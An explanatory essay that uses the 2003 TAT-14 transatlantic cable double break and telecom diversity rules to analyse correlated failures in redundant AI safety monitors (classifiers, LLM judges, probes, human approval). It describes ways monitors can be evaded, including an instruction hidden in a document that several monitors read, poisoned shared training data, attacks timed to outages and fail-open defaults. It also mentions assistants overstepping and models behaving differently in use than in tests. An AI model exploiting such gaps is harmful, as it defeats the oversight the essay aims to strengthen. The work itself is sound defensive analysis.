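# Correlated failure of redundant paths: the 2003 TAT-14 cable breaks and redundant AI safety monitors

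## Redundancy, independence and AI monitors

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which writes standards for electrical equipment, defines redundancy as the "provision of more than one means for performing a function" in its vocabulary entry *redundancy* (2015). Examples include a hospital with a diesel generator behind its mains supply and an airliner with two engines. Engineers use redundancy because adding a second ordinary component is often much cheaper than making a very reliable component almost perfect, which may not be possible at all. The backup helps only if it still works when the main component fails. In November 2003, the transatlantic cable ring TAT-14 lost both of its routes to Britain and France, although each route could cover for the other.

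AI developers also rely on redundancy. They apply several checks to a model so that if one misses a harmful request or action, another may still catch it. How much safety this adds depends on the quality of each check and, at least as much, on whether the checks fail on the same occasions.

### What a monitor is

A monitor is anything that checks an AI system's inputs, outputs, reasoning or actions and can raise an alarm. According to the *Technical primer* (2026) from the AI Security Institute, a British government body, monitors are meant to detect worrying behaviour early enough for an automatic safeguard or a person to step in. A monitor's miss rate is the share of harmful cases that it lets through, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags.

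The word "monitor" covers some very different things. One is a text classifier, a model trained to sort text into permitted and forbidden. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, runs classifiers alongside Claude Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they work during the conversation and stop the model from answering when a user asks for help with a potentially harmful hacking task.

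A language model can also act as a judge. The developer gives a general-purpose model written instructions and a record of events and asks for a verdict, so nobody needs to train a special classifier. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, can run commands on a user's computer, and in its "auto mode" a second Claude model examines the riskier commands before they run. If a user types "clean up old branches" and the assistant tries to delete branches on the shared server, the judge should block the deletion, since the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. The judge's inputs matter for its independence. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, it sees the user's messages and the assistant's commands but not the assistant's explanations, because a persuasive explanation could lead it to the wrong verdict.

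A probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes while processing a request, as input instead of text. Probes need little extra computation because the model has already computed the activations, as Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) note in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, which describes work that informed the probes Google now uses on its Gemini models. Probes can also be accurate. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) at the company Reflection AI compared a probe with a language model that read the same conversations as text. With each set to flag at most 5% of a set of harmless conversations, the probe caught 93.1% of the harmful passages and the text reader caught 72.7%.

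Fixed rules involve no learning. Under one such rule in Claude Code, the assistant stops and turns to the user after three blocked commands in a row or twenty in a session. Finally, a monitor can be a person. Outside auto mode, Claude Code asks the user to approve commands one by one. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the requests are probably harmless, but a rate that high also suggests that many people have stopped reading them.

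### The multiplication rule

Suppose two monitors each miss 1 in 100 harmful cases, and either one can stop an action. Out of 10,000 harmful cases, the first monitor misses 100. If the second misses its usual 1 in 100 of those, one case gets past both, so the pair does as well as a single monitor that misses 1 in 10,000.

The step that needs defending is "its usual 1 in 100". Failures are independent when knowing that one component failed does not change the probability that the other did. Without that assumption, the correct formula is

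P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A missed).

B's ordinary miss rate can replace the last term only if the two monitors' misses are independent. If their misses coincide completely, the last term is 1 and the same 100 cases pass both, so the joint miss rate is still 1 in 100 and the second monitor adds nothing. The misses can also coincide partly. If B misses 20 of the 100 cases that A missed, the pair lets through 1 in 500, which is twenty times the rate obtained by multiplying their individual miss rates, even though B catches most of what A misses.

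*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the rule for any number of layers, which is to multiply all their miss rates together, again on the condition that the layers fail independently. This condition matters more as layers are added. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safety techniques that each fail 1 time in 10. All ten fail together 1 time in 10 billion if their failures are independent, but 1 time in 10 if their failures are perfectly correlated.

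Alfano and colleagues' probe missed 6.9% of harmful passages, and the text reader missed 27.3%. If the misses were independent, both monitors would miss 1.9% of harmful passages. But the two rates alone allow a joint miss rate anywhere from zero, if the text reader caught everything the probe missed, to 6.9%, if it caught none of it.

Anthropic has published one comparison with enough detail to check the rule. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study in a test environment, and in each session it replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of these commands, including 6 that auto mode allowed. Auto mode blocked 937, including 800 that the testers approved. That leaves 110 commands, or 10.4%, that got past both. Multiplying the separate miss rates, 86.4% for people and 11.0% for auto mode, predicts 9.5%, or about 100 commands.

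The rule came close because the testers missed nearly everything, and the joint figure could not exceed the 116 commands that auto mode missed. The testers caught about 15% of the commands that auto mode also caught, but only six, or about 5%, of those it missed. Six catches are too few to support a firm conclusion, but the human backup seems to have been weakest where it was the only protection left.

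### The price in false alarms

Each monitor that can stop an action on its own can also stop a harmless one by mistake. Two monitors that each flag 2% of harmless actions will together flag 2% if their false alarms overlap completely, 3.96% if the false alarms are independent, and 4% if they never flag the same harmless action. Overlap therefore lowers the combined false alarm rate, even though it makes a second monitor less useful for catching what the first one misses. Five such monitors could stop up to 10% of harmless actions.

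Because harmful actions are rare, a 4% false-alarm rate means that nearly all alarms are false. If 10 of 10,000 actions are harmful, the monitor raises about 400 false alarms and at most 10 real ones. Reviewers will soon expect every alarm to be false. False alarms are a problem for users too. Anthropic released Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, knowing that this would divert many legitimate users' requests to a weaker model. Two months later, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported an update that cut those diversions by about 85%.

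Designers can avoid some of this by connecting the monitors differently. The judge in Claude Code runs a fast check on each command, then a slower check that reasons at length about only the commands the first one flagged. It blocks a command only if both checks flag it. On 10,000 real commands from Anthropic's staff, the slower check cut the false alarm rate from 8.5% to 0.4%, but on 52 real cases in which the assistant had overstepped, it raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17%. Requiring both checks to agree makes misses accumulate instead of false alarms. Kramár and colleagues use the probe alone for clear cases and pass only the uncertain ones, about 8%, to a language model.

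Multiplying the monitors' miss rates makes sense only where any one monitor can stop an action by itself. If two monitors must agree to block an action, or if one determines which cases the other sees, the second may be unable to stop an action that the first missed. This condition is easy to overlook when a developer advertises "two layers".

### Common causes and overlapping outages

In a common-cause failure, which engineers often call a common-mode failure, a single cause disables several components. For example, if a house has two smoke alarms on the same electrical circuit and neither has a battery, one blown fuse disables both. The IEC describes such failures as ones that would otherwise be considered independent, and warns that the possibility of them makes redundancy less effective.

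An overlapping outage consists of two failures with separate causes, the second of which occurs before anyone has repaired the first. Suppose a family owns two cars, and one is at the garage waiting for a gearbox. On the fourth day, the other car runs over a nail and gets a flat tire. Bad luck and a slow repair have left the family without a car. The repair window is the time from a component's failure until it works again, and during that time the system depends on the backup alone. The risk of an overlapping outage grows with the length of the window. If the second car breaks down about once a year, at random, a week-long repair leaves roughly a 2% chance of losing both cars, and a day-long repair about 0.3%.

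Nuclear regulators need this distinction because they estimate the risk of common-cause failures from reports of broken equipment. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) applies four criteria. First, two or more components must fail, or be in a state in which they would have failed on demand. Second, they must do so close enough together in time to make it uncertain whether the system would complete its task. Third, they must fail through "a single shared cause and coupling mechanism", where the coupling mechanism is whatever exposes all of them to that cause. Fourth, the failures must lie within the component's defined boundary. The two cars would meet the first two criteria but not the third.

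The remedies differ too. Moving one smoke alarm to another circuit solves the problem of the fuse, but a change like that would not have helped the family, who needed a quicker garage or a third car. An overlapping outage also does not show that the components were dependent. Independent failures sometimes coincide, even when the chance is 1 in 10,000, so one double failure with two known and unrelated causes is consistent with independence.

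Two AI monitors can be down at the same time because of a shared cause or by coincidence. If both run on the same cloud service, one fault there can switch off both. If one is offline for an update when the other crashes for an unrelated reason, the outages overlap by coincidence. A monitor can also fail while running normally, by classifying a harmful case as safe. Such misses cause no outage that would prompt a repair, so a cause that two monitors share can go unnoticed for a long time.

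### Defence in depth

Defence in depth means stacking several protections so that safety survives the failure of some of them. Nuclear plants are the standard example: operators try to run the plant reliably, but they also install systems to detect trouble and prepare for an emergency. The usual illustration is the psychologist James Reason's Swiss cheese model, in which each protection is a slice with holes and an accident happens only where the holes line up. Dung and Mai apply the Swiss cheese model to AI. They analyse methods of training safe models, not monitors, but the same arithmetic applies to both.

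AI companies say they rely on this approach. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes sandboxes for models under research, close monitoring of models in internal use and protections for publicly released models under the heading "Defense in depth across the model lifecycle". OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published three weeks earlier, describes the company's internal monitoring as a numbered stack. It starts with probes at layer 0, followed by a reviewer model, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and finally people. Anthropic also uses the term "defence in depth" for Fable 5 and concedes that no single safeguard on the model is a perfect defence. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described defence in depth as a strategy that developers were adopting to limit the damage when individual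 safeguards fail.

Developers sometimes give reasons to expect their layers to fail separately. In Claude Code, a probe scans web pages and files for planted instructions that might hijack the assistant, and the judge then examines the assistant's commands without seeing those pages. Anthropic argues that the two layers "compound", since text that fools the probe never reaches the judge. The argument is sensible, and the design makes one shared weakness less likely, but neither provides a joint miss rate. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) cites contrary evidence from an earlier test of seven defences around one model, in which failures were positively correlated in every pair the researchers could measure.

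If a developer knows only that each of two monitors misses 1 in 100 harmful cases, the share that both miss could be anywhere from zero to 1 in 100. To justify multiplying the two miss rates to get 1 in 10,000, the developer also needs to know how one monitor's misses relate to the other's.

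## What happened to TAT-14 in November 2003

TAT-14 was a ring of undersea optical fibre, about 15,400 km long, that linked the United States and Europe. A group of telephone companies that included BT and France Telecom owned it, and it carried calls and internet traffic from March 2001 until December 2020. Its northern route crossed the Atlantic from Manasquan in New Jersey to Blaabjerg in Denmark. From there the ring followed the European coast through Norden in Germany, Katwijk in the Netherlands and Saint-Valery-en-Caux in France to Widemouth Bay, next to Bude in Cornwall. The southern route ran from there back to Tuckerton, also in New Jersey, and a short link joined the two American stations.

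Traffic from Bude to New Jersey could therefore go straight across the southern route, or the long way round through France, the Netherlands, Germany and Denmark. The cable contained four pairs of fibres, two for traffic and two in reserve, so anything that cut the cable would normally cut all four. When a section broke, equipment at the landing stations sent the traffic the other way round the ring on the reserve pairs in the unbroken sections. The operators called this "reverse direction protection switching" in a description that a reader posted under Slashdot's *Transatlantic Cable Fault Disrupts Internet In UK* (2003). Since there were as many reserve pairs as working pairs, the ring had room for all the diverted traffic.

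One break turns a ring into a line, so each station can still reach every other, but by only one path. A second break in any other section splits the line into two disconnected pieces.

### Two faults, three or four weeks apart

The first fault was on the southern route, between Tuckerton and Bude. Accounts of its date differ slightly. Leo Bicknell, a network engineer, wrote on 25 November 2003 that it had existed for "the last 3 weeks or so". An anonymous Slashdot commenter dated it to 30 October, 26 days before Bicknell wrote. The law firm Pinsent Masons, relaying a CNET News.com report, dated it to earlier in November. BT expected to finish the repair, which would restore the ring's spare path, by the end of the week in which the second fault struck.

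The second fault came on the afternoon of Tuesday 25 November. A&A, a small British internet provider, lost its connection to most American destinations at about 15:39, according to a notice that a reader copied into g_attrill's forum thread *Ok, who tripped over the wire?* (2003). At 16:42, jmalcolm wrote in *TAT 14 failure* (2003), a post to the North American Network Operators' Group mailing list for engineers who run large networks, that the northern leg seemed to have failed about an hour earlier, with the southern leg already down.

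That evening McCarthy (2003) passed on the official notice in *Re: TAT 14 failure*. According to the notice, the second failure had disabled the protection path, and a restoration team was arranging temporary routes, which would take several hours. Some circuits were already back. A&A regained its American connections at about 07:46 the next morning, 16 hours after losing them. Neither break had been repaired by then, and service had returned because traffic had moved to other cables. Hours later, an engineer on France Telecom's international network was still waiting for "one leg at least" of TAT-14 to come back.

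### Who lost service and who kept it

BT's telephone services took most of the disruption, but customers of the internet providers Telewest and NTL also had trouble. One Slashdot commenter's customers reported losing about 75% of the data packets they sent from Europe to the United States and at least 30% of their website visits. Other commenters in Britain noticed no disruption. Some of the trouble came from congestion on the cables that still worked. A&A said that providers that had stayed connected were extremely slow because they were carrying extra load. The main problems were over by 26 November, according to *Mass USA/EU DNS Failure Hits ISPs* (MarkJ, 2003), on a British site about internet providers.

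Whether a circuit survived depended mostly on where it came ashore. The northern crossing was intact throughout, so Bicknell expected circuits from New Jersey to Katwijk, Norden and Denmark to stay up. Circuits that landed in London or France were likely to be down. Customers there could still use the northern crossing if they had arranged their own connection to Katwijk over another continental network. Such connections were probably not hard to find. Lockhart, who managed networks for the BBC, believed that a good deal of fibre ran between Britain and France through the Channel Tunnel's service tunnel (*TAT 14 failure*, 2003).

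Gillet (2003), in *Re: TAT 14 failure*, reported that France Telecom's own backbone had no congestion. It was running on 10 gigabits per second of capacity outside TAT-14, plus a smaller direct circuit to Copenhagen that still worked. The company was still adding another circuit of 10 gigabits per second so that it would not have to depend on its remaining capacity while it waited for the ring to be repaired. Gillet had heard that a repair would take days, not hours.

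### Which section failed, and why

The notice that McCarthy passed on placed the second fault on "Segment I", between the Netherlands and France. Pinsent Masons named the same section and added BT's remark that the fault lay in the French area of responsibility, so France Telecom would send a cable ship. Bicknell placed it between Bude and Katwijk. Both descriptions could refer to the same break, because the French station lies between Bude and Katwijk on the ring, and Bicknell may have been less precise. France's problems with the cable, which Gillet confirmed, also suggest that the break was between the Netherlands and France. A break between France and Bude would have left France its path north through Katwijk.

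Nobody who wrote about the outage at the time knew the cause of either fault. A week later, on 2 December, Yu (2003) was still asking other engineers in *OT: Cause of TAT-14 cut?* whether they had heard an official or speculative explanation. Yu suggested trawlers, earthquakes and sharks, and supposed that nobody would know for sure until a ship had pulled up the cable. The operators do not seem to have published an explanation since, or the dates on which they finished the repairs. The International Cable Protection Committee (ICPC), to which most cable owners belong, collects repair data from around the world, but its published statistics cannot supply these details because they are aggregated and do not identify individual cables.

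### Was it a common-mode failure?

Both TAT-14 routes were out at the same time, but on present evidence the outage does not qualify as a common-cause failure under the NRC's criteria. It would meet the first two but not the third, because no one has identified a shared cause or anything that exposed both sides of the ring to one. Slashdot's summary put the first fault just off the American coast. The second was in European waters more than three weeks later, so no single anchor or trawl net could have caused both.

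Ordinary accidents are enough to explain the breaks. Fishing causes about 40% of cable faults worldwide and anchors about 25%, according to the *Report of the Working Groups* (2026), produced by the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, with the ICPC. If two ships on opposite sides of the ocean damaged the cable, the breaks had separate causes. But the percentages describe cables in general and cannot establish what happened to TAT-14.

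A shared cause of the two faults remains possible. The same manufacturing flaw in both damaged lengths of cable, or a single faulty batch as their source, would be strong evidence of one. Logs would also be strong evidence if they showed that the first fault, or its repair, changed the electrical supply to the European side shortly before the second fault. Other records could show whether both repairs were waiting for the same ship, which would be a shared cause of long outages but not of the faults.

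In an older Atlantic case, one event did cut many cables. On 18 November 1929, an earthquake south of Newfoundland set off an underwater landslide, and twelve telegraph cables broke. Those nearest the epicentre broke at once, and others further down the slope broke one after another over the next 13 hours. In 1952, the oceanographers Bruce Heezen and Maurice Ewing used the times of the breaks to trace a fast current of mud along the seabed. A thirteenth cable on the same slope would probably have broken too, and faster repairs could not have kept any of the twelve working that day, so the owners needed a cable away from the slope.

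The evidence is often less clear than that. An article about an outage off Egypt, archived by News Sniffer, quotes an industry source who had lost three of four lines, which together carried 90% of the traffic. Three cable failures in the same waters suggest a shared cause much more strongly than two faults an ocean apart. But closeness alone doesn't prove one, so an investigator would still want to know what broke the cables.

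The TAT-14 record documents a first fault that had not yet been repaired and customers whose main and backup paths were both in the same ring. For those customers, an overlapping outage can become a common-cause failure. Suppose a London company had leased two circuits from different sellers, and both ran through TAT-14. After the first fault, both would have gone the long way round through Katwijk, and the break on 25 November would have cut them at the same moment. That break was the second of two separate faults for the operators, but the company would have lost both circuits to a single cause. Only a check of the physical routes would have exposed the risk beforehand.

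The first fault gave such a company little warning. Recorded Future's *Submarine Cables Face Increasing Threats Amid Geopolitical Tensions and Limited Repair Capacity* points out that most cable faults never become public because they cause no trouble that users can detect. When traffic switches successfully to the remaining path, the people who depend on the backup do not notice that they have lost it.

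### How often two repairs overlap

The chance of an overlapping outage can be estimated from two numbers. Suppose each side of a ring fails L times a year, at random and independently of the other, and each repair takes R years. The first side is then under repair for a fraction L × R of the time. The second side fails L times a year, and the same fraction of those failures will happen to fall within a repair of the first. That gives L × L × R double outages a year. The sides can also fail in the opposite order, which doubles the total:

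double outages per year ≈ 2 × L × L × R.

The approximation holds as long as each side works most of the time. If each side fails once a year and a repair takes 21 days (0.0575 years), the ring will have 0.115 double outages a year, or one about every 9 years. With 3-day repairs, it will have one about every 61 years. These rates are illustrative, because TAT-14's real fault rate does not seem to be public.

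Halving the repair time halves the number of double outages, and halving the fault rate reduces it to a quarter. The formula also works for AI monitors that go offline for unrelated reasons. If each of two monitors crashes once a month and takes two hours to restart, both will be down together about once in 15 years. If a restart takes a full day, this will happen about every 15 months. These figures count only outages, not problems the monitors miss while running.

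One fault a year on each side is a reasonable guess for a ring of this size. *The Future of Submarine Cable Maintenance* (Constable, Mauldin and Burdette, 2025) reports, from ICPC data, that cable ships made about 200 repairs a year worldwide between 2015 and 2024. Its model gives 209 repairs for 2025 on 1.6 million km of cable, or about two a year on a ring as long as TAT-14. The actual count for 2025 was lower, at just over 170, according to the ITU's *Submarine cable resilience* page.

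Regional repair rates differ widely from the world average. About 90 of the 209 modelled repairs were in the Southwest Pacific, which has only 17% of the world's cable. At the average rate for everywhere else, a ring of TAT-14's length would need about 1.4 repairs a year, and with 21-day repairs its double outages would be about 18 years apart. But faults per kilometre have been falling, so a cable in 2003 may well have failed more often than one does now. The world's cable network grew by 50% from 2015 to 2024 with no increase in repairs, which Constable and colleagues think may be partly due to deeper burial and better routes.

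Repairing an undersea cable takes at least 8 days by the ITU report's breakdown: 1 to 3 days to locate the fault, 3 to 5 to prepare a ship, 2 to 5 to sail to the site, 1 to 3 to join the fibres and 1 or 2 to rebury the cable. That doesn't include the time needed to find the cable and haul it up. The ship must also hold its position for 24 hours or more for each joint, so the crew has to wait for suitable weather. Most undersea faults therefore can't be repaired in three days. A customer can get a backup sooner by leasing a path on another cable, as France Telecom was doing the day after the second fault.

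*Strengthening Subsea Cable Resilience Through Protection and Restoration* (Panayamadam, 2026) reports average repair times longer than 8 days. In the table, the formula uses these averages and a rate of one failure per side per year.

| Repair time | Basis | One double outage in about |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | Illustration | 61 years |
| 15 days | North Atlantic average, from Panayamadam | 12 years |
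| 21 days | Approximate age of TAT-14's first fault on 25 November 2003 | 9 years |
| 30 days | Asia-Pacific average, from Panayamadam, who gives it as a minimum | 6 years |

TAT-14's first repair was slow by today's standard for the North Atlantic, but not extraordinary. At the time, some Slashdot commenters blamed managers for leaving the ring without a spare path, while others pointed out that few ships can repair cables and that those ships may be busy or far away.

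The average wait before a cable repair begins rose from under 20 days in 2012 to over 50 in 2024, according to the ITU report. Another ICPC analysis in the report covers 3,053 repairs from 2007 to 2024 and gives an average wait of 22.7 days but a median of only 8.0. The average is the right figure for the formula, because a cable that waits a year for repair leaves its partner without a backup for that whole year. The longest case that Panayamadam cites took 947 days, entirely because of regulatory delay. In Britain the typical wait is 3.66 days, which the report attributes to nearby depots and simple permits.

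TAT-14 may have had a double outage once before. In *2 breaks on TAT 14*, posted to the network operators' list on 27 October 2002, Skriver (2002) reported what seemed to be two breaks in the ring. One, between Manasquan and Blaabjerg, appeared to be some days old. The other, somewhere between Blaabjerg and Cornwall, dated from about 12:20 Central European Time the day before. Skriver also mentioned rumours that the second break was in the Netherlands and that one of the two would be fixed that evening. If this account is right, the northern crossing failed first that time, and Denmark lost both its paths to America while Britain kept the southern route.

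Two double outages in the ring's first 32 months would be more than the formula predicts. With one fault a year on each side and 21-day repairs, the expected number is about 0.3, and the chance of two or more is about 4%. That is less suspicious than it looks, because the ring attracts attention for having failed in this way, and many other cables did not. A higher fault rate would also be enough to explain it. If each side failed twice a year, the chance of two or more would be about 35%.

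Faults might also have clustered. Both double outages came in October and November, and if autumn storms or a busy fishing season raise the risk on both sides of the Atlantic, failures on the two sides are not fully independent. Bad weather would also lengthen repairs. A complete list of the ring's faults from 2001 to 2003 would help tell these explanations apart. Frequent faults spread evenly over the year would suggest a high fault rate, while faults bunched in the autumn would suggest a shared influence.

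## Listing what the monitors share

The first check on a set of AI monitors should be to list what they share, because this needs no statistics. The same kind of check would have warned the London company about its two circuits. For each monitor, someone writes down everything it needs to catch a harmful case, then marks whatever appears under more than one monitor. The list should include dependencies that aren't physical, such as a classifier's training data or an assumption about how the AI model behaves.

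### How network engineers trace shared risks

Network engineers put links in the same shared-risk link group if the links share a resource whose failure can affect all of them, such as a duct under a street or a power supply. Each group has a number, and each link is labeled with the numbers of all its groups. If one route uses links in groups 17, 42 and 88 and another uses links in groups 23, 42 and 91, a single failure of group 42's shared resource can disable both routes.

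Group numbers are useful because customers usually cannot see inside a provider's network. *RSVP-TE Extensions for Collecting Shared Risk Link Group (SRLG) Information* (Zhang, Gonzalez de Dios and colleagues, 2017), an internet standard, describes a customer that connects to a provider at two points so as not to depend on either. The two paths may still meet deeper in the provider's network, and the equipment at the second entry point cannot route around the first path without knowing what that path uses. The standard lets the customer request the first path's group numbers and pass them to the second entry point as a list to avoid. The numbers alone do not give a single customer device a map of the network. The provider can also refuse the request, and the customer then has to trust the provider's assurance that the paths are separate.

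A company that buys monitors from two vendors could ask for a similar list, with codes for each product's base model, cloud region and data sources. Vendors that would not publish those details might still let a customer compare codes.

In the United States, the law has required carriers of emergency calls to make such checks. In June 2012 a violent windstorm left millions of people unable to call 911, the emergency number, for up to several days. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecoms, found that carriers could largely have avoided or reduced the damage by following the industry's own best practices, as it recounts in the background to its *Second Report and Order and Second Further Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026). Several carriers could not identify the routes of their critical circuits until long after the circuits had failed.

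The FCC responded in 2013 with rules for the circuits between the equipment that directs 911 calls and the local exchanges that serve the call centres. Each year, carriers had to audit the physical routes, tag the circuits in their records so that nobody would rearrange them by accident, and remove all single points of failure. A carrier that could not remove a single point of failure had to explain why and describe what it was doing instead.

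The order distinguishes physical from logical diversity. Two circuits that use different transmission equipment are logically diverse, but one cut will disable both if they share a fibre. An audit therefore has to trace each circuit's geographic route. Carriers could do this from their records, and AT&T had built software that linked its circuit records to its records of physical facilities. Similarly, two AI monitors with different names and instructions may still share a component whose failure would disable both.

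One group suggested that carriers could test circuits by periodically switching them off. The FCC rejected this as a substitute for audits, partly because a test might interrupt emergency calls and partly because it "would not necessarily reveal lapses in the diversity of functional circuits". If both circuits run through one duct, switching off either leaves the other working, so the pair passes the test. Switching off one monitor to see whether its backup still raises alarms has the same weakness.

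### Why the record goes out of date

GAO's *Potential Terrorist Attacks*, a report by the US Congress's auditors, describes financial firms in New York that had bought lines from several providers so that they would have backups. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, they learned that all the lines passed through the same Verizon switching facility. Other firms had mapped their lines at the time of purchase and confirmed that the routes were separate, but the providers had since rerouted some of the lines without telling them.

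Carriers rearrange circuits for many business and operational reasons, and even a careful change that makes sense for one circuit can put it in the same duct as its backup. The FCC had seen this in outage reports going back to 2004, so it insisted on yearly audits when some carriers wanted to do them every three years.

A thorough audit can take a lot of work. The standards body ATIS (2006) worked with seven carriers and the US Federal Reserve to trace the main and backup circuits of ten banks. The 20 circuits turned out to consist of 68 segments, because the main carrier had hired other carriers for parts of the routes, and some of those had hired others in turn. Tracing them took about 2,500 hours and cost $209,000, or roughly $10,000 a circuit.

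The main carrier had designed four of the ten pairs to follow separate routes, and a year later all four still did. The investigators could find no reason except luck why two of them had stayed separate. The other two had a flag in the main carrier's records to prevent changes, but the subcontractors had never received it and could have moved their segments at any time. A subcontractor typically handled only one circuit of a pair, so it would not have known which route to avoid.

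Vendors of AI monitors can have subcontractors too. A vendor may license its base model from one company and rent servers from another, then replace either without renaming the product. The customer's list should therefore be dated, and the contract should require the vendor to announce such changes and to make its own suppliers do the same. The list need not be very detailed at first. ATIS concluded that circuit numbers, circuit types and building locations gave an adequate picture, and that street-level maps were hard to justify given their cost.

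American rules now require less paperwork. According to the FCC's *Small Entity Compliance Guide* (2026), older circuits still need yearly audits and tags, but internet-based 911 paths have a different standard, which emphasises automatic rerouting and equipment spread over different places. Since 10 August 2026, carriers no longer file a certification every year, but will file one and update it within 90 days of discovering a material change. That saves work, but it depends on somebody discovering the change, and the New York firms discovered theirs only in a disaster. A developer with several monitors would be safer updating its list after every known change and also checking it at fixed intervals.

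### Infrastructure

An inventory of AI monitors needs four passes, covering infrastructure, inputs, lineage and assumptions. Infrastructure means everything that must be running for a monitor to work, including its cloud region, its model provider, the network in front of that provider, the logging system and the alarm channel. The FCC's diversity rule covers alarms as well as calls. Carriers must monitor their older circuits over physically separate links, so that a fault that cuts a circuit is less likely to block the warning about it.

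On 18 November 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, whose network delivers about 20% of the world's websites, interrupted several AI services at once. SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare outage briefly takes ChatGPT, Claude and other services offline* (2025) lists OpenAI's ChatGPT and Sora among the affected services, says that Claude reportedly had trouble too, and puts the downtime at about five and a half hours. OpenAI and Anthropic are competitors with separate models, so a developer might reasonably use one company's model to back up the other's. But the affected services shared Cloudflare's network, which exposed them all to the same fault, making this a common-cause failure.

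The outage affected people trying to use the services, and there is no report that it disabled a safety monitor. A program that reached the same models by a route outside Cloudflare might have kept working, so the inventory should name the route to a model as well as the company that runs it.

The part of Cloudflare's system that failed, its bot detector, was itself a kind of monitor. ThousandEyes (2025), a company that tracks internet outages, traced the errors to the moment when the detector tried to evaluate a request. According to TheDayAfterAI's *Cloudflare Outage*, the newer version of Cloudflare's software returned an error when it could not load the detector's data file. The older version kept running and gave every request a score of zero.

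A system fails closed if it stops when a safeguard is unavailable, and fails open if it carries on without it. Cloudflare's newer software failed closed, which was disruptive but obvious. The older software kept producing scores that no longer distinguished people from bots, and their effect would have depended on how each website used them. If an AI monitor crashed and returned "no problem found" by default, the failure would be even harder to notice. The inventory should record what the system does when the monitor returns no result, returns one late, or returns the same result for every input.

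TheDayAfterAI also reports that the faulty file reached most of Cloudflare's regions quickly, because the system refreshes that file often. Two monitors in different regions still share a dependency if one automatic update reaches both.

A short outage in a shared service can let through more harmful cases than the monitors miss while they are running. Suppose two monitors each miss 1 in 100 harmful cases, independently, and both need a service that is down for five and a half hours a year. If the system fails open, every harmful case in those hours gets through, which is about 6 in 10,000 of the year's total if the cases are spread evenly. In the rest of the year, the pair misses 1 in 10,000. The joint miss rate is then about 7 in 10,000, and more accurate monitors would hardly reduce it. The rate could be higher if an attacker notices an outage and waits for the next one.

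Failing closed prevents those misses but stops the AI system for the same five and a half hours. A compromise is to block only actions that are hard to undo. For example, a coding assistant could keep reading files while the monitors are down but not delete any.

### Inputs

Monitors on completely separate infrastructure may still read the same document or log. If that source leaves something out, none of them can detect it. Suppose a log records the commands an AI assistant gives but not what the resulting programs do, and 1 in 100 harmful actions happens entirely inside those programs. Every monitor that relies on this log will miss those actions, so their joint miss rate can't fall below 1 in 100, however many the developer adds and however good they are.

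An attacker can also deceive several language-model monitors at once by hiding an instruction in a document they all read, such as a web page. Claude Code's judge avoids this because it never sees the pages that the assistant reads. To find out which monitors are exposed, a developer can plant a harmless instruction in a test document and see which of them react. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) recommends this kind of test for software tools that share prompts and sources.

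Some monitors take input from other monitors. If a language model summarises each case for a human reviewer, the reviewer depends on everything the summariser depends on, and the inventory should list those shared dependencies. Ghanem also points out that a person who reads a machine's verdict before forming a view is no longer independent of the machine. To avoid this, a reviewer could record a first judgement from the original evidence before seeing the verdict.

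Removing a shared input isn't always sensible. A judge that cannot see the user's request cannot tell whether the user asked for a deletion, so it would either block too much or miss more. Giving monitors partly different evidence is often better than withholding an input they all need.

### Lineage

Lineage is how a monitor came to make its judgements: its base model, training data, safety training and the company that built it. Ghanem's article is about AI models that write software, defend it and search it for flaws, but its six dimensions of sharing apply to monitors with little change. The table uses these dimensions and adapts the examples and checks.

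| Dimension | What two monitors might share | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The same web text or public collection of attacks | Ask vendors to disclose their sources |
| Model lineage | A base model, or a "teacher" model whose outputs trained both | Ask for the base model; compare errors on the same cases |
| Training procedure and vendor | The same safety-training data and tests | Compare products from different vendors; hide who wrote the text under review |
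| Tools and context | The same system prompt, retrieved documents or scanners | Compare configurations; plant harmless instructions |
| Method of checking | Both learned from examples, unlike a fixed rule or a mathematical proof | List the harms that fixed rules cover |
| Standard of judgement | The same written policy, or a model's own idea of what is normal | Ask whoever owns the policy to review it |

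Ghanem argues that buying from a second vendor, the most obvious way to get a different monitor, addresses the shared training procedure but only part of the shared model lineage. Different vendors usually train on overlapping public data and may build on the same base model, so organisational independence is weaker evidence than it used to be that their monitors differ. The engineering standard IEEE 1012 calls for technical, managerial and financial independence between those who build software and those who verify it, but two companies can meet all three conditions and still license the same model.

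The standard the monitors apply is easy to leave off the list because it isn't part of any monitor. Suppose a company's policy forbids its AI assistant to send customer records to "other companies" but doesn't mention freelancers. A classifier, a judge and a person may all apply the policy correctly and still let the assistant send the records to a freelancer. Another monitor with the same policy would allow it too.

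Shared lineage also lets an attacker target several monitors at once. Ghanem cites work showing that an attacker can plant misleading examples in public training data at modest cost. If two monitors were trained on data from the same source, the attacker has to do this only once.

The data row will often be hard to fill in because developers seldom disclose all their training data. It is safer to count "unknown" as shared until the vendor provides evidence otherwise. Sharing is also a matter of degree, so two monitors that share some web text are a smaller concern than two that share a base model. Researchers have measured correlated errors in pairs of models, but Ghanem treats it as a hypothesis that models with a common origin fail together across building, defending and testing software.

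### Assumptions

A monitor may also depend on an unwritten assumption, such as that the AI model behaves the same in use as it did in tests. Suppose a developer uses test conversations to train a classifier and a probe, set the alarm threshold for each, and decide how many cases people should review. If the model behaves differently in use, all three will have been based on the wrong examples.

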